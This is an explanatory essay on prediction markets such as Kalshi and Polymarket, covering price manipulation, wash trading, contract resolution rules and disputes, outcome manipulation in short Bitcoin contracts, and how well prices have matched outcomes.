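Correction can also fail when the manipulator has plenty of money and doesn't mind losing it. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) describes an experiment designed to favour such a manipulator. Traders received clues, each with a two-thirds chance of being right, about which of two outcomes had occurred. Other participants watched the trading and bet on the outcome. The manipulators knew the true outcome, had ample funds, and earned money only from the observers' mistakes. They misled the observers. Only one session included manipulators, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often.

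The unfilled offers in the order book remained informative, because the manipulators mainly influenced completed trades. On a real exchange, someone who doubts a sudden price change can check whether traders are still offering large amounts at the old price.

Both weaknesses matter most for secret events. If the price of a contract on an air strike rises from 5% to 30%, traders can't immediately tell from public sources whether the buyer is an insider, a manipulator or a gambler. Traders who copy suspected insiders make it easier to create a false alarm. An announced event is much harder to fake because anyone can check for the announcement.

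It is less clear that large markets are safe from such swings. Busier markets recovered faster in the experiments, but Rasooly and Rozzi argue that reversing a price change of the same size costs more in a very large market. Traders may also be more likely to think that an expensive purchase was made by somebody with information. Rasooly and Rozzi have not tested this because an experiment on that scale would cost too much.

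### Why volume is a poor guide to liquidity

Trading volume can be a misleading guide to how easily a price can be moved, because wash trading adds to volume without really changing what anyone owns. Rhode and Strumpf found accusations of "wash bets" in newspaper reports on New York's election betting between 1880 and 1944.

Wash trading on Polymarket was cheap because the company charged no trading fees during most of this period. Polymarket also did not check users' identities, so one person could open many accounts. Wash trading was potentially rewarding too, since many users expected the company to issue a digital token and give it away to active traders.

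In *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of accounts that trade mostly with one another. They gave each account a starting score based on how consistently it closed its positions, then repeatedly adjusted the score towards those of the accounts it traded with. A market maker who often closes positions but trades with the general public ends up with a lower score than an account whose trading partners all often close theirs too. The researchers counted trades between high-scoring accounts as likely wash trades.

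This method identifies nearly 25% of all Polymarket volume up to October 2025 as likely wash trading. The share reached almost 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and was back at about 20% in early October. By category, the share was 45% in sport, 17% in elections, 12% in other politics and 3% in cryptocurrency markets. In one week of March 2025, it reached 95% in election markets.

Nobody knows the true figures, because there is no confirmed list of wash trades to check the method against. Chaos Labs, a blockchain analysis company, had earlier produced a higher estimate for elections, attributing around a third of the volume in Polymarket's presidential market to wash trading, according to Fortune (2024). The two estimates cover different periods and use different methods, but both are large enough to make total volume unreliable.

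Yash Kanoria, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that wash trading adds neither liquidity nor information. Suppose the highest offer to buy is 1 cent and the lowest offer to sell is 3 cents, for 200 contracts. Two accounts can add a million contracts to the volume by trading the same 10,000 back and forth 100 times at 2 cents, but an outsider can still buy only 200 at 3 cents. The quantity on offer close to the current price is a much better measure of liquidity than volume.

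Wash trading may also distort Ibrahim and Zaki's comparison of prominent and obscure markets. It raises the number of trades, so some markets that looked busy may have been thin. If so, the difference in cost between truly busy markets and thin ones would be larger than their table shows.

### The rumours about Trump's health

A price can also swing without news when many people react to the same rumour. Over the Labor Day weekend of 2025, social media users noticed that President Trump had not appeared in public for several days, and some claimed that he had died. Roberts (2025) reports in *Investors are betting big on ‘prediction markets’ Kalshi and Polymarket* that Kalshi's price for Vice President JD Vance taking office as president by the end of the year rose to 15%. By Tuesday the rumour was clearly false. Trump remained in office, so anyone who bought at 15 cents and held to the end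 of the year lost their whole stake.

Roberts describes a flurry of bets, which suggests shared excitement more than a single order in an empty order book. Modest evidence could also have justified a rise to 15%. The article does not give the earlier price, but if it was 3%, the evidence would have had to be about six times as likely if Vance was going to take office as if he was not. Some traders might see several days without a public appearance as evidence that strong. To justify 99%, the evidence would have had to be about 3,200 times as likely, far stronger evidence than any rumour of this kind provides.

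The same thing happened on a smaller scale during the papal conclave, when white smoke briefly raised Pietro Parolin's price. In both cases traders had real but weak evidence, and better evidence soon replaced it.

### When Kalshi and Polymarket disagree

Prices on different exchanges often disagree, even in the largest markets, so comparing them is not a simple test for false moves. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026) examined the 2024 US presidential election, on which people traded $3.3 billion on Polymarket and more than $1 billion on Kalshi. The study counted only price differences that lasted at least half an hour and still found substantial and persistent gaps between the two exchanges. Thin trading is unlikely to explain these gaps, because so much money was traded.

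Part of the reason is that the contracts differed slightly. Polymarket paid out on the winner that media networks declared, while Kalshi paid out on who was inaugurated. A declared winner might die or withdraw before taking office, so the Kalshi contract should have cost slightly less.

That difference determines which price gaps traders can safely exploit. Suppose a candidate's Yes costs 60 cents on Polymarket and 63 on Kalshi. Ignoring spreads, a trader can buy Yes on Polymarket for 60 cents and No on Kalshi for 37, a total of 97 cents. The Polymarket contract pays $1 if the candidate wins and takes office, and the Kalshi contract pays $1 if the candidate loses. If the networks declare the candidate the winner but someone else takes office, both pay.

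If the prices are the other way round, the trader can again spend 97 cents on a pair, this time buying Yes on Kalshi and No on Polymarket. But this pair pays nothing if the declared winner never takes office, so a price gap in this direction may simply reflect that risk.

Even the safe version of the trade earns only 3 cents on every 97 cents invested, before fees, and the money stays locked up until the inauguration. The trader also needs accounts on both exchanges, and in 2024 Polymarket formally barred people in the United States. Small gaps between the two prices can therefore last even when neither price is wrong.

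When a price jumps suddenly, the size of the move on each exchange matters more than whether the prices match exactly. Huang's price differed by about 3 points between the two exchanges before Nvidia's filing, then rose by roughly 80 points on both. If it had risen that far on only one exchange, the likely explanations would have been a large order in a thin order book or a difference between the two contracts' rules.

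## How resolution rules move prices

Prices for what looks like the same event can differ between two exchanges because each contract pays according to its written rule, not readers' understanding of the event. The price reflects the chance that whoever decides the outcome will rule Yes.

In July 2006, North Korea fired a ballistic missile that landed outside its airspace. TradeSports had a contract on whether this would happen. News media around the world reported the launch, and many US government sources confirmed it. But the contract required the US Department of Defense to confirm it, and the department had not, so TradeSports ruled that the conditions had not been met. *Augur* (2015), the design paper for a later prediction market, uses the case to show how some people can be certain of one answer while others are certain of the opposite.

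Small differences in wording can change how a contract settles even when nobody disputes the facts. According to *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, Kalshi's contracts on New York's highest temperature use a weather station in Central Park, while Polymarket's use LaGuardia Airport, so both can settle correctly but differently. Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi shared the 2024 World Blitz chess championship. Polymarket's system could settle only one of them as Yes, according to *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025).

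### How a ruling moves a price while the facts stand still

A contract can pay in two ways. The event happens and the ruling is Yes, or the event does not happen and the ruling is Yes anyway. Writing E for the event, the chance of payment is

P(Yes ruling) = P(E) × P(Yes ruling if E) + P(not E) × P(Yes ruling if not E).

A hypothetical contract resolves Yes if two countries reach a "permanent peace agreement". Traders at first see a 5% chance of some agreement and a 40% chance that, if reached, it would satisfy the contract's rule. They see no chance of a Yes ruling without an agreement.

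| Day | What happens | Price in cents |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | No agreement yet (5% × 40%) | 2 |
| Monday | The two governments sign an interim agreement | 40 |
| Wednesday | The exchange publishes a note that seems to exclude interim agreements | 1 |
| Friday | The people who decide the outcome rule Yes | 100 |

Only Monday's rise reflects a real event. The fall from 40 cents to 1 and Friday's jump from 1 to 100 both come from changes in how people read the rule. On a chart, Friday's jump looks the same as the papal one. If traders judge rulings correctly, jumps from 1 cent that follow a ruling should be as rare as those that follow news.

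The last part of the formula also sets a minimum price. If officials rule Yes on one in every 500 events that did not happen, a contract on an impossible event is worth 0.2 cents.

### How Kalshi decides

Kalshi decides outcomes itself. Each contract's terms state the rule and name the source, such as the National Weather Service's final climate report for a temperature contract. According to Kalshi's help pages from December 2025, some contracts close when the outcome occurs and others at a listed date and time. Kalshi then takes from one to more than twelve hours to determine the result, depending mostly on when the source publishes. Traders can press a "Request to Settle" button, which prompts a review but does not oblige Kalshi to act.

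Outside descriptions agree that Kalshi makes the final decision but differ on who within the company makes it. DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* says that Kalshi's internal markets team decides, and that an Outcome Review Committee of the company's board can make binding rulings in disputed cases. Underdog's *How Markets Are Settled*, a help page from a betting company that uses Kalshi's exchange, says that the committee settles markets in general.

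Some contracts pay an amount between $0 and $1. Under an amendment Kalshi filed with its regulator in November 2024, if missing data or another problem leaves the outcome unclear, the exchange divides the dollar between the two sides in a way it considers fair. It can also postpone the date if it cannot get a measurement on time. According to DeFi Rate, Rule 6.3(c) lets Kalshi settle at the last traded price when it considers the outcome unresolvable. If Yes last traded at 30 cents, holders of Yes get 30 cents per contract and holders of No get 70.

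This power can make the same event's price move differently on two exchanges. *It's Not on the House*, the law firm Steptoe's commentary on a case in which Kalshi and Polymarket ruled differently, notes that one operator may see enough evidence to pay while another sees an ambiguity that calls for its discretion. A contract at 30 cents would then jump to 100 cents on one exchange and stay at 30 on the other.

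Kalshi can also make plain mistakes. In January 2026, it wrongly settled contracts on how many games National Football League teams would win. It first refunded what holders of the correct Yes contracts had paid, then, after a public outcry, credited them with the rest of the $1, according to an email quoted in Next Event Horizon's *Why Wasn't Kalshi Paying Traders That Won NFL Futures Bets?*

### The Alaska Senate contract

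On the evening of November 16, 2026, nearly two weeks after election day, a Kalshi contract on a Democratic win in Alaska's Senate race cost 99.9 cents. The Associated Press (AP), a news agency that declares election winners, had not yet called the race (Hanson, 2026, *Bettors wager on when AP will call Alaska Senate race*). People had traded more than $65 million in the market.

The vote count helps explain the price, because traders could do the arithmetic themselves. The Democrat, Mary Peltola, had 140,637 first-choice votes (49.94%) and the Republican, Dan Sullivan, had 129,424 (45.96%). AP estimated that officials had counted 97% of the vote. If neither candidate won a majority, officials would transfer the votes of eliminated candidates to those voters' next choices. By these figures, Sullivan needed about 78% of the uncounted and transferred votes to win. AP declares a winner only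 when it sees "no scenario that would allow the trailing candidate to close the gap", which is a stricter test than a 99.9% probability.

The contract runs until the new senator is sworn in, but Kalshi may resolve it early if at least four of eight named news organisations, including AP, declare a winner and none contradicts them. Kalshi introduced early resolution for election contracts in an October 2025 filing, telling regulators that its members wanted their money sooner.

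A contract's price can depend on whether it may resolve early or only at the swearing-in. The US Justice Department had sued over the election and appealed after a judge dismissed the case, and Alaska's Republican governor had suggested that a state investigation might affect who took the seat. Suppose traders had seen a 2% chance that Peltola would win the count but never be sworn in. If the contract could pay only at the swearing-in, it should have cost no more than 98 cents. If it could resolve early, four news organisations could trigger payment before the legal disputes ended. A price of 99.9 cents therefore implies that traders expected early resolution, thought the legal challenges had almost no chance of keeping her from the seat, or both.

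Kalshi also had a much smaller market, with about $50,000 traded, on when AP would call the race. Only a public call by AP counts. A statement that a candidate is projected to win does not count, and neither does a call that AP has "written, decided internally, or prepared for publication" but not made public. At about 4:30 p.m. Eastern time that Monday, the price of a call by the end of Tuesday briefly reached 69%. By 7 p.m. it was below 40%. A week earlier, traders had put the chance of a call before November 14 at about 67%, but none came by then. Prices moved this much even though traders in the main market had almost no doubt about who would win.

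### How Polymarket decides

Polymarket leaves most rulings to outsiders, through a system called UMA. Polymarket's documentation from late November 2026 describes these steps:

1. Somebody proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750.
2. For two hours, anyone can challenge the proposal by posting the same amount. If nobody does, it becomes final.
3. A challenge opens a new round, in which somebody proposes an outcome again.
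4. If somebody challenges this proposal too, holders of the UMA token decide. They debate for 24 to 48 hours and then vote for about 48 hours.

A disputed resolution takes four to six days in all. Trading stops only once the contract resolves, so the price can keep moving during the dispute. For example, EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026) reported on December 6 that challengers had rejected two proposals to resolve a contract as Yes. The contract concerns accounts attributed to Bitcoin's unknown inventor, and the ruling depends on whether accounts that Arkham, a data company, labels as the inventor's had qualifying activity.

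A successful proposer gets the bond back plus a $2 reward, according to Polymarket Guide's *UMA Oracle*. Risking the $750 bond to earn $2 is worthwhile only for someone who is right more than 99.7% of the time, which should discourage guesses. But a proposer who also owns contracts can gain much more. Suppose a trader buys 100,000 Yes contracts at 1 cent after the event has clearly failed to happen, and then proposes Yes. The trader risks $1,750, including the bond, for a profit of $99,000. The attempt is profitable on average if the chance that nobody objects is above about 1.7%. Polymarket Guide's *The Market Resolution Process* introduces a wrongly resolved baseball contract by noting that the system relies on someone being available to dispute an incorrect proposal.

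One defence is to restrict who may propose an outcome. According to Polymarket's documentation, anyone can propose one, but Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, notes that a newer version of UMA's program can limit proposals to a list of approved accounts. By November 2025, the public record showed two changes to that list, but not which earlier contracts the restriction had covered.

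Another change may shorten disputes. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* describes a program for Polymarket that lets each question have its own bond and challenge period, within set limits, and sends disputes straight to the token vote. In late November 2026, Polymarket's documentation still described two rounds of proposals.

Polymarket can also publish "additional context" while a contract is trading. These clarifications must not change the question's fundamental intent, but they can change which outcomes look likely. Nechepurenko counted 1,549 official clarifications among 185,550 questions up to November 2025. Polymarket published most of them before anyone had proposed an outcome, so traders often learned how it interpreted the rule while they could still trade.

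### Khamenei's death and the missing jump

A rule can also stop a price from jumping. In early 2026, Israeli airstrikes killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader. Kalshi had a $54 million market on whether he would be "out as Supreme Leader" by various dates. It froze the market, saying it did not allow trades directly tied to death, and did not pay Yes holders the full $1 that the market's title implied.

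In March, traders filed a class action over what they called a "death carveout", Hanson reports, citing Reuters. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, replied that the company had followed its published rules and that "not a single user walked away losing money from this market". Kalshi paid about $2.2 million in reimbursements. It conceded that its wording had been "grammatically ambiguous" and later standardised its terms so that, when a key figure dies, contracts settle at the price before the death.

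Mansour's reply does not fully answer the complaint. A buyer who had paid 20 cents for a contract could get a refund and still receive 80 cents less than the title suggested. Kalshi's defence is stronger if buyers could have read the exclusion beforehand, but Kalshi weakened it by admitting that the wording was ambiguous.

The exclusion also changes what the price means. Let a be the chance that a leader leaves office alive before the deadline, and d the chance that the leader dies in office before then. Suppose that a death comes without warning and that the contract then settles at its current price, p. The fair price satisfies

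p = a + d × p, which gives p = a/(1 − d).

If a is 10% and d is 20%, the leader has a 30% chance of being out by the deadline, but the contract is worth 12.5 cents. If a newspaper reported 12.5% as the chance of a new leader, its figure would be far too low. A trader who had not read the rule might pay 25 cents for the contract and would lose half of that on average.

### Ukraine's minerals and a "permanent" peace

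*The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Polymarket contract in March 2025, with about $7 million in trading, on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Although no qualifying agreement existed yet, somebody proposed resolving the contract to Yes. Others challenged the proposal, but the token vote ended in Yes, and the buyers of Yes collected $1 per share.

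The case shows how a ruling could turn almost worthless contracts into winners. Liu and colleagues describe a general incentive to manipulate such rulings. Once the true answer is clear, the losing side trades near zero, so an attacker can buy it and then try to win the vote. If the attacker wins, each contract bought at 1 cent pays 100 cents. The Ukraine outcome alone does not prove that anybody did this, since voters can also misjudge a rule in good faith.

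The dispute over peace with Iran was harder to resolve. In June 2026, the United States and Iran announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. Polymarket's $345 million contract required a "permanent" end to hostilities, and traders disagreed about whether an interim agreement was enough, according to Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*. As of June 15, the token holders had not decided. Until they did, the price depended on how they would interpret "permanent", and more reports confirming the agreement could not settle the question.

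### Who holds the votes

Dina reports that nine token holders controlled half of UMA's voting power. If they agreed, they could decide almost any dispute. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* also warns that large holders can influence rulings. In July 2026, Vigna reported in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process for establishing the truth is open to manipulation.

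To protect its votes, UMA has voters commit to their answers in secret before revealing them, and those who vote incorrectly lose some of their staked tokens. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), the system is also meant to make buying enough tokens to control a vote cost more than any possible profit. Large holders also have a reason to be honest, since their tokens would lose value if people stopped trusting the rulings.

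Liu and colleagues doubt that penalties and the risk to the token's value are enough to keep UMA voters honest. In UMA, the winning vote defines the correct answer, so there is no independent check on it. If the majority is wrong, the penalty falls on the honest minority, and a voter who expects this has a reason to join the majority. The possible loss from a fall in the token's value also doesn't depend on how much a voter can gain from a particular contract. A holder might accept a $1 million loss on tokens to win $3 million on a bet.

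As a remedy, they propose a second review by a trusted body, which could overturn a vote and take the tokens of anyone who voted wrongly. Before each vote, the system would also check that the tokens at risk were worth more than an attacker could gain. In simulations using past Polymarket data and mid-range assumptions about the cost of checking evidence, rewards of about $120 or less attracted enough voters for 99% of the disputes that passed this check.

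Kalshi's own staff decide how its contracts resolve, which avoids the risk of a captured vote. Liu and colleagues rate this approach as safe from both honest errors and manipulation, but expensive, because employees have to handle every contract. Their rating assumes that the operator is honest and careful. The football contracts show that Kalshi can get a result wrong, and the Khamenei market shows that traders may distrust its reading of its own rules.

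### How common disputes are

Disputes are rare but tend to involve markets with high trading volume. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous, 2026) found that 1,634 of 529,408 resolved Polymarket markets, or 0.31%, were disputed. These markets accounted for 5.8% of the trading volume in the full sample.

Other studies give higher rates. Nechepurenko counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals (1.0%) up to November 2025, and *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* puts the share at about 1.5%. Part of the difference probably comes from the mix of contracts. Most of the markets in Mahrous's sample date from 2026, when Polymarket was adding many standardised markets. The dispute records that Mahrous could not obtain are mostly for older markets.

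Few disputes reach a vote. In Nechepurenko's data on the newer versions of the system, 1,403 disputes led to a fresh proposal, and only about one in eight of those questions drew another challenge. The median time from that second challenge to a final answer was between 2.8 and 3.7 days, depending on the version. Liu and colleagues found that more than half of the original challenges concerned proposals submitted too early, rather than the meaning of words.

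The risk depends heavily on where the answer comes from. Mahrous reports these rates:

| Source of the answer | Markets | Share disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Price feed on a blockchain | 3,907 | 0.08% |
| Sports official | 212,163 | 0.15% |
| Financial data feed | 13,128 | 0.26% |
| The contract's description alone | 126,708 | 0.66% |
| No identifiable source | 12,746 | 1.01% |
| Entertainment reference, such as a box-office tracker | 475 | 3.79% |

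The entertainment figure comes from only 18 disputes. For contracts on whether a public figure or news outlet mentions a certain word, like Kalshi's on "Warner Bros", the rate was 1.64%.

Mahrous also compared disputed markets with undisputed ones on similar subjects, from the same quarter and with the same type of source. Each extra school grade of reading difficulty in the rules went with 23% higher odds of a dispute (uncertainty range 14% to 34%). The odds were 3.8 times as high for rules that covered at least one special case, such as a postponement, as for rules that covered none. Such clauses do not necessarily cause disputes, because contract writers probably add them where they expect trouble. Among contracts with such clauses, those that covered more cases had fewer disputes.

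None of this makes individual disputes predictable. Even among the 5% of markets that looked riskiest at launch, only about 1.7% ended in a dispute.

### Changing the outcome to win the bet

A trader who pushes a contract's price away from its true value has to keep buying from everyone who disagrees. Changing the outcome avoids this problem, because other traders cannot correct the price after the contract has paid out. In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) find evidence of outcome manipulation in very short bets on Bitcoin.

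On February 12, 2026, Polymarket launched contracts on whether Bitcoin would rise or fall over the next five minutes. The closing price was a single reading from Chainlink, a data feed that averages prices from several large exchanges. Suppose Bitcoin is slightly below its starting price with ten seconds left, and "Up" contracts cost 5 cents. A trader can buy 50,000 of them for $2,500, buy enough Bitcoin to push it above the starting price, collect $50,000 on the contracts, and then sell the Bitcoin. Even after losing $5,000 on the Bitcoin, the trader would make $42,500.

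Dai and colleagues looked for such trades on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. After the launch, net order flow (the imbalance between buying and selling) in the last ten seconds of each five-minute window rose by about 50%. The increase was 3.9 times as large in windows where the contract traded near 50 cents, when a small move in Bitcoin's price was most likely to decide the result. In those windows, about a quarter of the final price change reversed within ten seconds, as one would expect if the trades did not reflect new information about Bitcoin.

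They then classed a tenth of the windows, about 1,600 in two months, as manipulated, choosing those with the most unusual final trading. The table shows how often the less likely side won, grouped by its chances just before the close.

| Contract before the close | Normal windows | Windows with a push towards the less likely side |
|---|---|---|
| Close to even | 41% | 65% |
| One side at 90% to 100% | 1% | 34% |

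The 34% alone does not prove manipulation. Dai and colleagues selected these windows for heavy late trading, and a large order moves Bitcoin's price whatever the buyer's motive. Real news in the last ten seconds would also make the less likely side win more often. The comparison with Polymarket's fifteen-minute contracts is better evidence of manipulation. Those contracts used the same settlement rule, but order flow before their close rose by only about 7%, and the price did not reverse afterwards. Over fifteen minutes, Bitcoin usually moves too far for a small final push to change the outcome.

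Dai and colleagues identify 821 of the roughly 243,000 accounts that traded the contract as likely manipulators. Those 821 accounts made $8.2 million in the suspicious windows, when ordinary traders lost $7.6 million, and broke even in the others. Since the researchers chose the accounts for their profits, some may have just been lucky.

On August 7, Polymarket began settling these contracts on an average price, and on August 14 it lengthened the averaging period to 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds now moves the settlement price only a sixth as much. After these changes, the unusual trading largely disappeared, and the remaining pushes against the favoured side succeeded no more often than in normal windows. In the 79 days before the change, 921 accounts that met the study's test made $7.4 million in suspicious windows. In the next 79 days, the same accounts made $8,000. Any group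 selected for past profits would probably do worse later, but a fall this large is hard to explain by luck alone. Kalshi's help pages described a 60-second average for its own cryptocurrency contracts as early as December 2025.

### How many sudden moves come from rules

Nobody seems to have measured what share of sudden price moves comes from rulings, clarifications or manipulated outcomes. That share can't be inferred from the low rate of disputes, because jumps from 1% to 99% are also rare, and even a few hundred disputed contracts could make up a noticeable part of them.

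For ordinary news events, the share is probably small. When Fan and colleagues decided the outcome of contracts on their 208 geopolitical events from the first news report alone, they matched Polymarket's ruling for 98% of the contracts. The median gap between the first report and the moment when a price first reached 95% and then stayed above 90% was two minutes, far too short for a dispute and a vote. But their sample left out contracts on statements and maps, where wording is more likely to matter. The 98% is therefore weak evidence about contracts on a "permanent" peace or on the exact words of an earnings call.

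The share was probably much larger in Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts until August 2026. The 1,600 suspicious windows in two months roughly match the total number of disputes Nechepurenko found up to November 2025, although most of those windows may not have involved a jump from near zero.

Researchers could get a better answer by comparing the time of each jump with the time of the first news report and with the blockchain timestamps of proposals, challenges and clarifications. Nechepurenko planned to examine prices around these steps but did not do so.

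## How well prices have matched outcomes

Exchanges have settled enough contracts for researchers to compare prices with results on a large scale, usually by grouping contracts by price and counting how many in each group paid out. Suppose 100 contracts traded at 20 cents and 10 of them paid, while another 100 traded at 80 cents and 90 of them paid. Accurate prices would have been about 10 and 90 cents, so the actual prices were too close to 50 cents.

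### The calibration slope and the Brier score

The calibration slope expresses this kind of error as one number. Researchers convert prices and frequencies to log odds,

L(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)),

which are zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above it. They then fit a straight line:

L(frequency) = a + b × L(price).

If a is 0 and the slope, b, is 1, prices match frequencies. A slope above 1 means prices sit too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme. If a is not 0, Yes happens more or less often than prices imply across the whole range. In the example, a is 0. A price of 20% has log odds of −1.386 and a frequency of 10% has log odds of −2.197, so b is 2.197/1.386, or about 1.59. The 80-cent group gives the same slope.

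The Brier score measures how close each price came to the result. For one contract it is

(p − o)²,

where p is the price as a fraction of a dollar and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. In the 20-cent group, the ten winners score 0.64 each and the ninety losers 0.04, which averages 0.10. The 80-cent group also averages 0.10. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

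Good calibration does not require any skill. Half of the 200 contracts paid out, so a forecaster who quoted 50% for every one of them would be perfectly calibrated and completely uninformative. The Brier score exposes this, because it splits into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − separation + uncertainty.

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each group's price and its frequency, here 0.1², or 0.01. Separation (statisticians call it resolution) is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, here 0.4², or 0.16. Uncertainty is r(1 − r), where r is the overall frequency, here 0.25, and no forecaster can change it. The traders in the example therefore score 0.01 − 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.10. The forecaster who always says 50% has zero miscalibration and zero separation, and so scores 0.25.

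### Calibration by subject and time

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* applies these measures to 353 million trades in about 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. The table gives some of the slopes for Kalshi, grouped by how long was left until the contract closed.

| Subject | Under 1 hour | 12–24 hours | 2–7 days | 1 week–1 month | Over 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
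| Sport | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

Political prices were too close to 50% at almost every distance from the close. Raising a price's odds to the power of the slope gives an estimate of the actual odds. A political contract at 70 cents a week before the close has odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33. With a slope of 1.83, these become about 4.7, a probability of about 83%. On the last day, weather prices were too far from 50%. With the final-hour slope of 0.69, a weather contract at 80 cents corresponds to a probability of about 72%. Both conversions assume that a is zero, which is only roughly true.

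Politics nevertheless had the best Brier score of the six subjects, 0.119, compared with 0.185 for sport. Its miscalibration was by far the worst, at 0.024 against almost nothing elsewhere, because traders priced both likely and unlikely events too close to 50%. But they were much better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, with a separation of 0.147 against 0.063 for sport. Part of this difference may come from the questions, since many political outcomes are easier to foresee than the winner of a basketball game.

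*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* offers two possible explanations for the slopes, though the data cannot confirm either. Committed partisans may keep betting against each other and hold political prices near the middle, while weather traders may overreact to the latest forecast.

The number of trades also makes these slopes look more precise than they are. All trades in a contract share one outcome, and related contracts often win or lose together. Allowing for this makes the margins of error about 50 times as wide as they would be if trades were independent. Margins of error shrink with the square root of the sample size, so 2,500 trades contain about as much information as one independent bet. The political trades on Kalshi come from only about 850 events, and one of them, the 2024 presidential election, attracted enormous sums. Traders gave Donald Trump close to a 60% chance and he won, which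 by itself makes political favourites look underpriced.

The pattern extends beyond that election to contracts on governors and New York's mayor. On Polymarket, the average slope for politics was 1.45. The Polymarket result is weaker confirmation than it seems, because people on both exchanges were betting on many of the same elections.

None of these slopes applies to the prices at which the largest jumps begin and end, because the analysis leaves out every trade below 5 cents or above 95, where a one-cent change has a large effect on the log odds. For example, a slope of 1.83 would turn a price of 1 cent into a probability of about 0.02%, but the estimate included no trades at that price.

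### Sports prices in the last ten minutes

Sport has the most trades and the quickest results, so it is easier to see there how accuracy changes as a market nears its close. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) studied 23 million Kalshi trades on the winners of professional basketball, baseball and ice hockey games between March and May 2026. Between four hours and half an hour before the close, prices matched outcomes almost perfectly. In the last ten minutes they no longer did, and the slope rose to about 1.6 in basketball, 2.1 in baseball and 4.6 in hockey. Hockey teams trading between 10 and 40 cents in those minutes almost never won.

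The favourites in these data were too cheap. Moshrefi's preferred explanation, that people with losing bets overpay for the other side as a kind of insurance, would have made them too expensive.

Much of the pattern may arise because the study counts time back from the end of the game, when the market closed. Nobody knows in advance when that will be. Suppose a hockey team is a goal behind with three minutes left and trades at 20 cents. If it fails to score, the game soon ends, and the trade counts as one from the last ten minutes. If it equalises, the game goes to overtime, and the same trade usually falls into an earlier group. The last group therefore contains mostly failed comebacks, even if 20 cents was the right price. Basketball teams can more easily come back and win without overtime, which fits the smaller error there. The pattern therefore doesn't show that a team trading at 20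 cents during a game has no chance.

Moshrefi also examined parlays, contracts that pay only if several results all happen. If the results are independent, a parlay's fair price is the product of their separate prices. For example, a parlay on eight teams priced at 70 cents each should cost 0.7⁸ dollars, or 5.8 cents. Moshrefi compared actual prices with this product for 12,639 parlay trades over 15 days. The sample included only games at the stage when prices for single results were well calibrated, and no parlay combined two results from the same game.

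| Results combined | Median price relative to the product |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.01 |
| 8 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 1.22 |
| 11 | 1.31 |

By this standard, short parlays were fairly priced and long ones were too expensive, though fewer than 70 trades combined more than ten results. Buyers of long parlays may pay extra for the thrill of a large prize, or sellers may charge extra for the risk of misjudging so many games at once.

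A second finding fits less well. Parlays priced at 30 cents won only about 24% of the time, and those at 40 cents about 30%. At such high prices, most parlays must combine only a few results, and the table shows almost no markup on those. Chance could plausibly explain the gap, because the sample covers two weeks of games and one loss by a popular favourite can make hundreds of parlays lose at once.

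### Markets and poll-based models in 2024

Election prices can be compared with forecasts from statistical models, which turn polls and past results into probabilities that several organisations publish daily. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, scored markets and models on the 2024 US elections, partly with data that Kalshi supplied. They calculated a Brier score for each day of the last month or so and averaged the results.

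| Forecaster | President | 7 battleground states | 19 Senate races | 24 House districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.090 | 0.229 (16 districts) |
| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.090 | 0.241 |
| PredictIt | 0.219 | – | – | – |
| Silver Bulletin | 0.241 | – | – | – |
| The Economist | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.108 | – |
| FiveThirtyEight | 0.252 | 0.230 | 0.094 | 0.192 |

PredictIt is a smaller exchange that limited each trader to $850 per contract. The last three rows are models. Every market beat every model on the presidency, and Kalshi beat both available models in each of the seven battleground states.

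Crane and Strumpf also tested whether anyone could have made money by following a model. Their imaginary trader bought one contract on Kalshi each day, choosing the side to which the model gave a higher probability than the market did. On the presidency, this trader would have lost 92 cents of every dollar by following Silver Bulletin or FiveThirtyEight and the whole dollar by following The Economist. In the battleground states, the losses were 50 to 83 cents. In the Senate races, the trader would have lost 7 cents with The Economist and gained 5 with FiveThirtyEight.

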